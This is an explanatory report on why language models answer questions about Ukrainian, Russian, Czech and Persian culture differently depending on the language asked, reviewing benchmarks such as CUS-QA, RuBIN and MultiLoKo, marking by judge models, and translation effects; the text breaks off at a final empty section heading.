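# Differences in what language models know about a culture when the same question is asked in different languages

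## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text and then writes answers to questions, in dozens of languages. It sometimes answers the same question differently in different languages. This matters most for questions about the history, customs or everyday life of a single country, because much of the writing about these subjects is only in that country's language.

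The question "Who was hetman of Ukraine in 1918?" is «Хто був гетьманом України у 1918 році?» in Ukrainian and «Кто был гетманом Украины в 1918 году?» in Russian. Hetman is an old title of Cossack leaders, and the answer is Pavlo Skoropadskyi, who ruled under it from April to December of that year. A model might answer correctly in Ukrainian and English, but in Russian name Symon Petliura, a leader of the uprising that removed Skoropadskyi.

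The model may lack the fact in Russian, but there are other possible explanations. It may have misread the Russian sentence, or the translator may have changed the question slightly. The wrong answer may be a matter of chance, and a second try would give the right one. The Russian wording may also have led the model to follow the way Russian texts describe the events of 1918. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and we cannot tell them apart from a single score. The open question is whether translating a question helps the model use knowledge it didn't show in the first language, or keeps it from using knowledge it has.

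### How a model comes to hold a fact

Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that came next in the text become slightly more probable. If many sentences place Skoropadskyi near "hetman" and "1918", these adjustments add up, and his name becomes a likely continuation of a question about the hetman of 1918, even though the model has no separate table of facts.

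The training procedure does not mark «Скоропадський», «Скоропадский» and "Skoropadskyi" as names for the same man. Models still form links between languages during training, but these links are incomplete. The *source language* of a fact is the language in which people have mainly written it down, and a *target language* is any other language in which someone asks about it. *Transfer* occurs when a model that answers correctly in the source language also answers correctly in the target language.

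A *closed-book question* is a question the model must answer from its training alone, without documents or search. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so a test of one of these chatbots measures the search as well as the model.

A *culture-specific question* has an answer that is well known within one country or community and little known outside it. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) is a set of such questions for Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Native speakers browsed Wikipedia in their own language for facts that people in their country would commonly know (roughly 10,000 people at minimum) and outsiders would not. The researchers then checked every question and rejected 22% as too obscure, too widely known, wrong or unclear. For Ukraine, this left 755 text questions, mostly on geography, history and culture, and 403 about photographs. One of the people photographed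 is Skoropadskyi, whose first name is given as "Pavel", the Russian and Czech form, in the English reference answer. Marking even a simple answer like this one therefore requires a decision about spelling. For open-ended answers, many researchers leave that decision to a *model judge*, a second language model that compares each answer with the reference.

Questions of this kind are *locally sourced*, meaning someone first wrote them in the local language from local material. The *local language* is the main language of the culture a question is about. For the hetman question, it is Ukrainian, and Russian is a third language alongside Ukrainian and English.

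A *culture-agnostic question*, such as one in physics, needs no local knowledge, so it serves as a control for *proficiency*, which is how well a model understands and writes a language whatever the subject. A model that does worse on physics questions in Ukrainian than in English is less proficient in Ukrainian. *Knowledge access* is how readily the model retrieves a fact when asked in a given language, after accounting for proficiency.

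### How much text each language has

W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) ranks Russian seventh and Ukrainian eighteenth among the languages of the web.

| Measure | English | Russian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of websites, 15 August 2026 (W3Techs) | 49.5% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Wikipedia articles, December 2026 | 7.27 million | 2.13 million | 1.45 million |
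| Active Wikipedia users, December 2026 | 252,465 | 16,655 | 4,863 |

Counting websites is a crude measure because a shop's one-page site counts as much as a newspaper's whole archive. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, instead estimates each language's share of web pages, at about 20% for English and 3.75% for Russian. The English share therefore depends heavily on the method, but the Russian share barely changes.

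The volume of text matters more for training than the number of sites. Commercial developers seldom publish what they train on, so open collections of training text are the best public guide. One of them, described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), contains about 541 billion words of Russian and 25 billion of Ukrainian, or roughly 21 to 1. It also has 322 billion words of Spanish, 90 billion of Polish and 11 billion of Slovak. For the next release, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, counted 16 trillion tokens of English and 13 trillion for all other languages together, including 81 billion of Ukrainian. That is about 200 English tokens for every Ukrainian one. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because they removed near-duplicate pages across the entire Ukrainian collection but, to save computing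 time, only within each separate web crawl for English.

Researchers call a language "low-resource" when little text exists to train on. Russian has far less text than English but more than almost any other language, so it is not low-resource. Ukrainian is somewhere in the middle. It has a small fraction of the text that Russian has, and less than a third of what Polish has, though Polish has a similar number of speakers. But Ukrainian still has 25 billion words in one text collection, where Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has under three million. The gap between Ukrainian and Russian is smaller on Wikipedia, which has two articles in Ukrainian for every three in Russian.

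About 5% of the 885 million Russian documents in the 2025 collection come from sites with Ukraine's .ua ending. That is some 44 million documents, nearly as many as the 47 million in Ukrainian. The crawls behind the collection date from 2012 to 2023, and the balance between the two languages in Ukraine may have shifted since. In W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use Ukraine as server location* (2026), 68.5% of the sites are in Ukrainian, 21.2% in Russian and 8.3% in English. A model can therefore learn a good deal of local knowledge about Ukraine from Russian text, some of it presumably by Ukrainian authors.

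Some of it exists only in Ukrainian, however. Libovický and colleagues gave their Ukrainian question writers random starting pages from a pool of 197,000 Wikipedia articles, and 187,000 of those had no counterpart in any other language. (The writers could click onwards from there, and only a quarter of the text questions came from the starting pages themselves.)

### Language gap and consistency

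The *language gap* is a model's score in the local language minus its score in English on the same questions, so it is positive when the model scores higher in the local language. *Consistency* is the share of questions the model answers correctly in both languages, out of those it answers correctly in at least one.

A model can get the same score in two languages while answering different questions correctly. For example, it might answer 100 questions about Ukraine in both Ukrainian and English and get 50 right in each language, but only 32 right in both.

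| | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| Right in Ukrainian | 32 | 18 |
| Wrong in Ukrainian | 18 | 32 |

The language gap is 50 − 50 = 0. The number of questions right in at least one language is 50 + 50 − 32 = 68, so consistency is 32/68, or 47%. For 36 of the 100 questions, the model is right in one language and wrong in the other, which the gap does not show.

If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, the model would on average get 25 questions right in both, and consistency would be 25/75, or 33%. If it got the same 50 questions right in both languages, consistency would be 100%. A consistency of 47% therefore means that the model in the example carries some knowledge between the two languages, but far from all of it. Transfer in the same table is 64%, because 32 of the 50 questions right in Ukrainian are also right in English. Studies that use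 different denominators can report different percentages for identical behaviour.

Consistency alone also can't show whether the extra correct answers all come from one language. If a model gets 60 questions right in English and 30 of those same 60 in Ukrainian, and no others, consistency is 50%, close to the first example, but the model gets nothing right in Ukrainian that it misses in English. A comparison therefore needs both numbers, and enough questions. With 100 questions and the pattern in the table, the chance selection of questions could by itself produce a gap of about 12 points in either direction.

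Other papers use the word "consistency" differently. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, use a measure called RankC, which compares how a model ranks all the candidate answers in two languages, whether or not its first choice is right. They also point out that agreement is not always desirable. A model asked whether to leave a tip after a restaurant meal might properly answer yes in English and no in Japanese, because the customs differ. The answer to the hetman question should not change with the language, because the question names the country and the year.

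### Two directions of translation

To compare languages, researchers need the same question in each of them, and they get it in one of two ways.

Researchers can translate an English test into the local language, as in Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of a well-known English exam-style test. This method is cheap and gives every language the same questions, but *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tests can carry over the cultural assumptions of the English original. For example, a low score in Ukrainian on a translated question about American law is weak evidence of what the model has learned about Ukraine.

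Researchers can also take a locally sourced question and put it into English, as Libovický and colleagues did by having each Ukrainian author write the English version too. These questions are about Ukraine, and their English wording may sound unnatural or lose a detail. A model that scores lower on them in English may have trouble with the translation, or may hold the fact mainly in Ukrainian.

A drop in score after translation therefore means different things in the two designs, and in either one the translation itself can change the score. Mixing the designs is one reason the literature looks contradictory. Zhang and colleagues note that some studies find English the better language to ask in, even for local matters, while others find that the local language helps. Their own explanation is that a raw score difference reflects only the net result of proficiency and knowledge access, which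 can affect the score in opposite directions.

The puzzle goes back at least to *GeoMLAMA* (2022), in which Yin, Bansal and colleagues tested 11 models of the time on 3,125 fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one about the colour of a wedding dress in a named country, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. They expected each country's own language to work best, but it did so only for Iran. The best language was most often English for China and India, and Persian for the United States. They attributed this to reporting bias. People rarely write down what everyone around them already knows, so an Indian author has little reason to mention which side of the car the driver sits on. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin, because it rested on word counts for a single topic, staple foods, and some counts were as low as three. The models also mostly scored only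 2 to 15 percentage points above random guessing. Yin and colleagues wrote the sentences in English first, so the versions in the other four languages are translations.

### Who is affected

The most obvious harm is to people who ask in the weaker language. Libovický and colleagues observe that the questions that matter to users vary by region, and that a question about local politics or geography may be irrelevant to speakers of any other language. A Ukrainian pupil asking about Ukrainian history is affected more by a model's weakness in Ukrainian than by any weakness in its knowledge of American history, though a general test would be more likely to catch the weakness in American history.

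Ukrainian speakers also pay more for the same service. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, and the software that divides text into tokens splits Ukrainian words into more pieces than English words. According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), the same content costs on average 2.2 times as much to process in Ukrainian as in English. Complicated word endings are only part of the reason, because Polish and Czech have comparable grammar and cost less. The paper attributes the rest to the shortage of Ukrainian training text, which leaves fewer ready-made tokens for Ukrainian words. The Polish and Czech figures are consistent with this explanation, but three languages are too few to establish the cause.

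In *CUS-QA*, the models sometimes answered local questions better in English than in the local language. Where the local language does better, the gap can harm outsiders. A foreign journalist, an aid worker or a child of emigrants may ask about Ukraine in English and get a wrong answer to a question the same model would have answered correctly in Ukrainian. Russian-speaking Ukrainians are a separate case because they ask about their own country in a language whose training text comes mostly from another one. Few users ask the same question in two languages, so most have no way to notice these differences.

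## Scores on Ukrainian and Russian cultural questions in each language

*CUS-QA* allows a direct comparison of Ukrainian and English because its contributors wrote each question in both languages. The nine contributors to the Ukrainian part grew up in Ukraine and were studying at universities in the Czech Republic. Each could write only one item per Wikipedia page, which limited how many questions came from a single article. Libovický and colleagues corrected 8% of the items, mostly for typing and grammar errors, and found no major problems in the English versions.

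Some questions are easy even for a visitor, such as the name of Kyiv's main street (Khreshchatyk). Others are about the colours of the Nyva football club or the leader of the Ukrainian People's Republic until April 1918 (Mykhailo Hrushevskyi). The English version of the last question uses the abbreviation "UPR" for the republic, which is probably harder to recognise than the Ukrainian «УНР».

Libovický and colleagues split the 755 text questions into a development set of 385, whose answers were public, and a final test set of 370, whose answers were hidden. They told each model, in English, to play an experienced trivia contestant and answer briefly in the language of the question. Each model answered each question once, closed-book.

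### Ukrainian and English on the same questions

Each figure below is the percentage of the 370 test questions for which a language model acting as judge accepted the answer. "70B" in a model's name means 70 billion parameters. The GPT and Gemini models are commercial products of OpenAI and Google, and anyone can download the other five.

| Model | Ukrainian | English | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
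| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 72.2 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9 | 63.0 | +5.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 59.7 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.3 | 51.9 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2 | 54.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.7 | 45.4 | +0.3 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 26.8 | 28.4 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7 | 34.1 | −8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6 | 27.8 | −3.2 |

Asking in English seems to help only the weaker models. The newest models in the table date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

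Most of the gaps are small enough that they could be due to the choice of questions. For a single score near 50%, the 95% margin with 370 questions is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 370), or about 5 points either way. The margin for a gap is roughly 1.96 × √D / 370, where D is the number of questions the model gets right in one language and wrong in the other. Libovický and colleagues don't report D. If it were 36% of the questions, as in the invented example in the previous section, the margin would be about 6 points. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, the margin would be about 7 points for a model that gets half the questions right.

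Only Llama 3.1 8B's gap is certain to exceed this margin. It got 95 questions right in Ukrainian and 126 in English, and a difference of 31 exceeds the margin even if no question was right in both languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 22 more questions right in Ukrainian, which exceeds the margin only if D was at most about 126, a third of the test. That is plausible for a model that is usually right, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. GPT-5 got four more questions right in Ukrainian and Llama 3.3 got ten more right in English, but these differences are too small to mean much.

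The results for Czechia and Slovakia strengthen the evidence for the overall pattern. Across these two countries and Ukraine, the four commercial models did better in the local language in 11 of 12 comparisons. The five downloadable models did better in English in 12 of 15, and in the three exceptions the difference was less than one point. The comparisons are not independent because they share questions, but chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent split.

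General ability does not fully explain the pattern. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each scored 60.0% on the questions about Czechia when asked in Czech, but in English Llama scored 63.1% and Gemini 54.2%, a gap of nearly nine points. The cause could be the marking or the mix of languages in the models' training text, which can't be seen in the table or the test.

### How the marking changes the result

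Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. To check its judgments, Libovický and colleagues had native speakers mark five models' answers to the development questions. Two people marked each answer, and it counted as correct only if both accepted it.

| Model | Human markers, Ukrainian | Human markers, English | Judge, Ukrainian | Judge, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
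| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.9 | 47.8 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6 | 40.8 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 | 34.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.3 | 29.4 | 21.8 | 32.5 |

With human marking, Llama 3.3 scored four points higher in Ukrainian and Llama 4 Scout nine points higher. The judge's marks showed almost no difference for either model. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored about eight points higher in English with human marking, so the judge did not cause their advantage in English.

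Llama 4 Scout's nine-point difference between the two languages is 34 questions out of 385. That is more than the sampling error if its correct answers in the two languages overlap at least as much as they would by chance, which is safe to assume. The two small models' differences also exceed the sampling error on this assumption, but they favor the other language. Llama 3.3's lead of 16 questions could be due to chance.

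The judge made more mistakes in English than in Ukrainian. Averaged over the five models, it accepted a wrong answer on about 9% of the items in English and 3% in Ukrainian, and rejected a right answer on about 7% in English and 3% in Ukrainian. It also accepted wrong answers more often in English for Czechia (8% against 2%) and Slovakia (7% against 2%). Libovický and colleagues noticed that the same questions misled the judge whichever model had answered, but they found no feature that those questions shared. Names can be spelled in several ways in English, which may be part of the reason. For example, the English reference answer to a question about a street in Kharkiv is "Chernyshevskaya", the Russian form of a name that a Ukrainian would write as "Chernyshevska".

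Llama 3.3 also seems to have graded its own answers more leniently. In Ukrainian, it marked about 10% of its own wrong answers as correct, but only 3 or 4% of the other models' wrong answers. A model that gets a fact wrong when answering is presumably less likely to detect the same error when grading.

No one marked the commercial models' answers by hand, so their true gaps are unknown. We can roughly correct their scores by assuming that the judge accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as it did for Llama 3.3. It accepted 94% of Llama 3.3's right answers in both languages, along with 19% of its wrong answers in English and 10% in Ukrainian. If *p* is the true share of right answers, the expected English score is 0.94*p* + 0.19(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to GPT-5's 72.2% gives a true score of about 71% in English, and the same method gives 75% in Ukrainian. GPT-5's lead in Ukrainian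 would then be about 4 points instead of 1. The correction gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 70% in Ukrainian and 59% in English. Llama 3.3 goes from scoring about three points higher in English to scoring about two points higher in Ukrainian. These estimates rely on rounded figures for one model, so only their direction deserves much trust.

The human marks are also imperfect. The markers agreed less often on English answers (Cohen's kappa 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) than on Ukrainian ones (0.84). Disputed answers counted as wrong, which lowered the English scores slightly more. The kappa values imply disputes over roughly 10% of the English answers and 7% of the Ukrainian ones. Counting half of the disputed answers as right would move the gap towards English by one or two points, less than the four and nine points in question.

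The markers also recorded whether everything in an answer was true, whether it kept to the question, and whether it was grammatical and in the right language. When answers had to meet all these criteria, Mistral 7B's score fell from 29.4% to 14.8% in English and from 21.3% to 15.1% in Ukrainian. It lost its English advantage mostly because its English answers contained unrequested information. Llama 3.1 8B still did better in English, scoring 27.3% compared with 20.3% in Ukrainian.

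Some of the published tables contradict each other. The detailed results for Ukraine repeat the judge's development scores for Czechia for every model, so the 57.4% in Ukrainian and 56.0% in English listed for Llama 3.3 are Czechia's figures. The judge's scores in the table above come from the comparison across languages, where each country has different figures. But these scores don't fully match the published counts of the judge's errors. For Llama 3.1 8B in English, the counts imply that the judge accepted 29% of answers, but the comparison gives 34.8%. The Ukrainian figures all match, and perhaps the English answers came from separate runs. If the lower English figures are right, human marking moves the gap towards Ukrainian for the two larger models but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral.

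The wording of the instructions affects scores much less than the marking does. Libovický and colleagues tried four more instructions in Ukrainian and four in English, some sober and some theatrical. Llama 3.3 averaged 53.1% in Ukrainian and 54.0% in English, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.6 points. Llama 4 Scout's scores varied more in English, by 2.7 points.

### Subjects and photographs

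History questions make up about a quarter of the Ukrainian text questions, and the language they were asked in made almost no difference to the scores. With the strict human marking, all five models scored within three points of each other across the two languages. Llama 3.3 got 42% right in Ukrainian and 39% in English, Llama 4 Scout 34% and 36%, and Llama 3.1 8B 23% and 25%. The differences were much larger on questions about culture, where Llama 4 Scout was 13 points better in Ukrainian and Llama 3.1 8B was 11 points better in English. This evidence is only tentative, because the development set had only about 70 culture questions and a language model sorted the questions into subjects. It does suggest that an example about a hetman is not typical of the questions with the largest differences.

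Neither Ukrainian nor English gave models a reliable advantage on questions about photographs. On the 199 test questions about Ukrainian photographs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.2% in Ukrainian and 40.7% in English, and GPT-5 scored 37.2% and 36.2%. Llama 4 Scout did better in English, scoring 23.6% compared with 15.1% in Ukrainian.

In the human marks on the development pictures, Llama 4 Scout scored 29.9% in Ukrainian and probably about 26% in English, a gap of about four points. The counts of judge errors imply the English figure. The summary of the results instead gives 17.2% for English, which would make the gap about thirteen points, but that score appears to belong to a smaller model, Llama 3.2 11B.

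### Asking about Ukraine in Czech, and about Czechia in Ukrainian

English has a special position in these models, so comparing only Ukrainian and English can't show how well cultural knowledge transfers between languages in general. Libovický and colleagues therefore used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to translate each country's questions and reference answers into the languages of the other two. The judge gave Llama 3.3 70B these scores on the development questions.

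| Questions about | In Czech | In Slovak | In Ukrainian | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 57.5 | 52.3 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Slovakia | 43.6 | 43.8 | 24.9 | 47.1 |
| Ukraine | 40.8 | 39.0 | 54.5 | 54.3 |

Llama 3.3 answered 57.5% of the questions about Czechia in Czech but only 30.0% in Ukrainian. Poor Ukrainian cannot be the whole reason, since the same model answered 54.5% of the questions about Ukraine in Ukrainian. It evidently stores many facts about Czechia that it does not produce when asked in Ukrainian. The scores of smaller models fell proportionally more. EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, went from 35.5% in Czech to 8.3% in Ukrainian.

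Bad translation explains little of this. One person checked a sample and rated 90% of the translations into Ukrainian as perfect, and most of the rest had only minor flaws. Even if every flawed translation had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the loss would be about 10 points, but Llama 3.3 lost 27. The marking is a more serious concern because human markers did not check any of these translated answers. A Czech name can be spelled more than one way in the Ukrainian alphabet, so the judge may have rejected some right answers.

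In the other direction, Llama 3.3 lost about 14 points when it received the questions about Ukraine in Czech and 16 in Slovak. It lost either five points or none between Czech and Slovak. Speakers of the two languages largely understand each other, and the two countries formed one state for most of the twentieth century. Libovický and colleagues warn that some of their Czech and Slovak questions overlap because of this shared history, which would make transfer look easier than it is.

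English differs from the other foreign languages in the table. Llama 3.3 did about as well in English as in the local language for all three countries. A model could therefore score similarly in Ukrainian and English even if its knowledge depends on language. It may have learned a lot about Ukraine from English text, or its knowledge may carry over well only to English.

Libovický and colleagues did not include Russian. Their Czech and Slovak results are a poor guide to how models would score in Russian, because Russian shares most of its alphabet with Ukrainian and there is a large amount of Russian text about Ukraine.

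### Russian songs, memes and proverbs

*RuBIN* (Lazukova and Piontkovskaya, 2026), one of the main tests of Russian cultural knowledge, uses multiple-choice questions built from phrases widely known in Russian culture. The full set has 5,000 questions on songs, films, cartoons, proverbs, riddles, slang and memes, and many require the model to choose how a phrase ends. A language model wrote the wrong options, and people checked that they were plausible and grammatical.

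In *RUBIN*, Lazukova and Piontkovskaya also had native speakers living in Russia answer the 5,000 questions. At least half of the answers were right on 4,216 of them. For MERA, a public Russian leaderboard for language models, they kept 783 test questions, mainly from the rest. This makes the leaderboard harder but weakens the claim that it measures common knowledge. If most Russians choose the wrong ending to a phrase, a model that does the same hasn't been shown to lack knowledge that most Russians have.

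One published example is about a video in which a Shiba Inu falls into a river. The right answer is the catchphrase «Это фиаско, братан» ("This is a fiasco, bro"), while the three wrong options are long, formal descriptions of the dog's behaviour. A model without any knowledge of the meme could pick the right option by its style. This question is in the easy group, and others may be better made, but it shows why scores on four-option questions, where chance alone gives 25%, are hard to interpret.

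The available scores are for very small models. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with one to two billion parameters. Their own model, Gamayun, scored highest, at 35.2%. Five others scored between 29% and 33%, and two Llama models scored 25.0%, no better than guessing.

Podolskiy and colleagues attribute Gamayun's lead to its larger share of Russian web text. They also note that models that other developers adapted to Russian after the main training improved little and sometimes got worse. One of them scored 29.0%, three points below the Qwen3 model it was based on. This fits the idea that a model learns cultural facts mainly during its main training and few from later training. But Gamayun differs from the other models in much more than its share of Russian text, and it leads the next model by only 2.2 points. Lazukova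 and Piontkovskaya also contributed to Gamayun, so some of the same people worked on both the test and the top-scoring model.

These scores have no English counterpart, and the MERA version has questions in Russian only. Lazukova and Piontkovskaya examined what they call the cross-linguistic robustness of RuBIN, but for many of its questions an English version would be a different test. A proverb's ending depends on its exact words, its rhythm and often its rhyme, so a model that cannot complete the English translation of a Russian proverb may still know the proverb.

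Exam questions would be easier to translate, but they are often not about culture. Podolskiy and colleagues complain that the Russian part of INCLUDE, a test made up of local exam questions in 44 languages, contains excerpts from driving tests and medical protocols. A model's score on such a test is weak evidence of whether it knows Russian songs or films.

### Quiz questions in Russian

"What? Where? When?" is a long-running Russian-language quiz in which a team has one minute to solve a riddle that often depends on a hidden clue. In *LlaMa meets Cheburashka*, Lifar, Protsenko and colleagues tested Llama 3 405B, a large model from 2024, on questions from this game. They found that its Russian and its reasoning were strong, and attributed its errors largely to poor knowledge of culture-specific facts. Better reasoning strategies, some of which combined several copies of the model, improved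 accuracy by 6%.

Asking the questions in English too would have helped show whether the model lacked these facts or only failed to retrieve them in Russian. The published summary mentions only questions from the Russian-speaking community.

Taktasheva, Shavrina and colleagues had earlier collected almost 30,000 quiz questions in Russian for *CheGeKa*, 416 of which are used as a test. On this test, human teams gave exactly the expected answer 64.5% of the time. The best commercial models on the leaderboard in September 2025 were Gemini 1.5 Pro with 53.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 52.6%, and both are now old.

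Kuznetsova, Byzov and colleagues (2025) built a newer and harder set of questions in *Do Open Large Language Models Know What, Where, and When?* They took 3,526 questions from a quiz website, removed those that needed pictures or that people had played fewer than 100 times, and kept 2,600 from 2018 to 2025. They tested 14 downloadable models. The best, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, answered 32.4% correctly, and a version of the same size that does not specialise in reasoning answered 20.3%. The average human team answered 45.8%.

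To choose a model for marking, Kuznetsova and colleagues tested seven models as candidate judges against human markers on 260 answers. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.94 for GPT-4.1, and they chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.93, because it was cheaper. They checked marking in only one language, and *CUS-QA* shows that a judge that is reliable in one language may be less reliable in another.

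The quiz only partly measures knowledge of Russian culture. Some of its questions are Russian puzzles about world culture, including a painting by Banksy, the arrival of potatoes in China, the construction of the Sagrada Família and the national motto of Switzerland. The best model scored 48.7% on technology, while even the strongest models rarely exceeded 27% on cinema, games and sports, which Kuznetsova and colleagues describe as more culturally grounded. However, the film questions may also contain harder riddles. No model exceeded 17% on questions that required restoring a missing word or letter, which test wordplay as much as knowledge.

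The share of teams that solved a question was also only weakly correlated (0.19) with the best model's success on it. On questions that more than 90% of the teams solved, the model's accuracy was about 62%. At least some of its failures on these easy questions have a cause other than missing cultural knowledge, because the two published examples are not specifically about Russian life. One is about a prisoner who demanded release after clinical death, and the other is about a dining car on a German tram line.

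Kuznetsova and colleagues did not test models in English either. They found that large open models of 2025 did worse than the average team at a Russian quiz, but their results do not show whether the same models would have done better or worse in English. MultiLoKo, a set of locally sourced questions in 31 languages including Russian, is better suited to that comparison.

### Ukrainian exams and the missing three-language test

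Ukrainian has a comparable stock of exam questions. Libovický and colleagues list a set of about 3,700 that Paniv and colleagues published in 2025, taken from the national school exams (ZNO). The set covers Ukrainian history and literature but does not focus on regional knowledge, so a total score mixes local facts with ordinary school subjects. INCLUDE adds 182 Ukrainian exam questions. ALM-bench, a test with pictures, has 269 questions in Ukrainian and also asks its questions in English, but its Ukrainian versions are machine translations that people corrected.

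*SPLIT* (2026) compares language models' replies in Ukrainian and English to people in crisis. It distinguishes fluency from "cultural grounding", an understanding of Ukrainian speakers' norms, emotional expectations and unspoken references. There is no single right reply to a person in crisis, so the comparison cannot show whether a model knows a fact in one language but not the other.

None of these tests puts the same cultural question to a model in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The 755 text questions of *CUS-QA* already exist in two of the three languages, so a Russian version with human marking would need no new questions. The current Ukrainian and Russian scores come from different questions, models and marking methods, so the difference between them doesn't show the effect of language.

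## How translation changes a cultural question and its score

A translator who puts the hetman question into English has to decide how to translate «гетьман». "Who was hetman of Ukraine in 1918?" keeps the title, but the word means less to most English readers than to a Ukrainian. "Who led Ukraine in 1918?" is easier to read but has more than one right answer, because Hrushevskyi was in power for the first months of that year. Adding "a title of Cossack leaders" in brackets gives the reader a hint that the original lacks. Any of these choices can change a model's score, even though its knowledge of Ukraine stays the same.

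### Lost nuances, merged terms and added hints

Some of the clearest examples are in Persian. *PERCUL* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) contains 592 short stories that each imply a Persian custom, object, dish or person without naming it, and the model has to pick the right one from four options. In one story, a mother hears that her daughter came first in an exam, fetches a small container, and circles the girl with fragrant smoke while silently reciting a prayer. The right answer is that she burned espand, the seeds of wild rue. One of the wrong options is that she lit an incense stick.

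GPT-4o then translated the stories into English, and the accuracy of the best model from each leading family fell by 6.6 to 14.5%. To find out why, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues examined the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top model at 81.7%, answered correctly in Persian but wrongly in English.

About 19% of these were translated correctly but lost a nuance. Respecting bread, for example, has a meaning in Persian culture that the English words don't convey. Another 27% had translation errors because English had no equivalent term. Persian has separate words for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and nabat (crystallised sugar), but the translation used "sugar bowl" for all three. If the answer depends on which bowl is meant, even an Iranian could not work it out from the English. The remaining 54% were translated accurately, but the model still got them wrong.

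On a smaller number of questions, the model was wrong in Persian and right in English. The translations of these questions had often added an explanation. For example, "Abgoosht" became "Abgoosht (Persian lamb stew)", and "Tombak" became "Tombak (a type of Persian drum)".

These shares allow a rough estimate of how much of Sonnet's drop came from faulty translation. Suppose we exclude every loss with a faulty translation, and also every gain, assuming a hint caused it. The remaining losses are 54% of all losses, and since total losses are larger than the net drop, the remaining losses equal more than half of that drop. Some of them may still be due to chance, because a model that is unsure of an answer may change it whenever the wording changes, and the study has no comparison with stories reworded in Persian.

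A translation can also change a question even when every word is correct. *CulturalRiddles*, a 2026 collection by Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, has a German riddle that asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, and the answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate". The English version matches the German word for word but gives less reason to read the day first. Nguyen and colleagues supply English versions only as reading aids and warn that these versions may lose information needed to solve the riddle.

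Names are another weak point, as with the Kharkiv street that appears under its Russian name in the English side of CUS-QA.

Translating a question from English into Ukrainian can reveal its answer through grammatical gender. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. A Ukrainian translator must choose between «він» for the trophy, which is masculine, and «вона» for the suitcase, which is feminine, and either pronoun shows which noun is meant. Winogrande, a well-known English test, consists of puzzles of this kind.

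*Recovered in Translation* (2026) compares new automated translations of English tests into Ukrainian and seven other languages with existing translations. Models generally scored higher on the new versions, so part of their apparent weakness in Ukrainian came from poor translation. Winogrande was a partial exception, because in Bulgarian an older version made with professional translators gave better results than the automated one.

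These problems are more likely in long texts than in short ones. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026), an automated check of five tests in 20 European languages, found that translation quality fell as passages got longer. The Persian stories are therefore harder to translate than a one-line question about a date or a name.

### How MultiLoKo separates the question from the language

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) provides the fullest comparison for short factual questions. It contains 500 questions in each of 31 languages, but does not include Ukrainian.

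They started from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language between 2016 and 2021. Annotators rated how widely known the topic of each passage was, on a five-point scale from one town or region to worldwide, and kept passages on topics known at most within one country. They also dropped politically sensitive topics, which probably removed much of recent Russian history. Native speakers then wrote questions that had one short answer and required combining information from different parts of the passage. Reviewers from another company checked the questions. Two more people answered each question, and it was dropped if either disagreed with the writer's answer.

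Human translators put the questions from the other 30 languages into English, and the English questions into the other 30 languages. Google Translate did the same in both directions. For Russian, this gives four combinations of question and language:

| | Asked in Russian | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written in Russian | A | B |
| Questions written in English | C | D |

The *mother tongue effect*, another name for the language gap, is A − B, the score on Russian questions in Russian minus the score on the same questions in English. The *locality effect* is A − C, the score on Russian questions minus the score on translated English questions, with both sets asked in Russian. Hupkes and Bogoychev subtract in this order in their summary of the metrics but reverse it in the main text. A positive A − C means the local questions were easier for the model, so a test translated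 from English would underrate the model.

The mother tongue effect compares scores on the same questions in two languages, so it does not depend on how hard the questions are. The locality effect compares scores on two different sets of questions, and part of it may come from one country's writers having written harder questions than another's. For instance, Tagalog had the second-highest average score of all 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its question writers wrote easier questions.

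### What English hides and what it reveals

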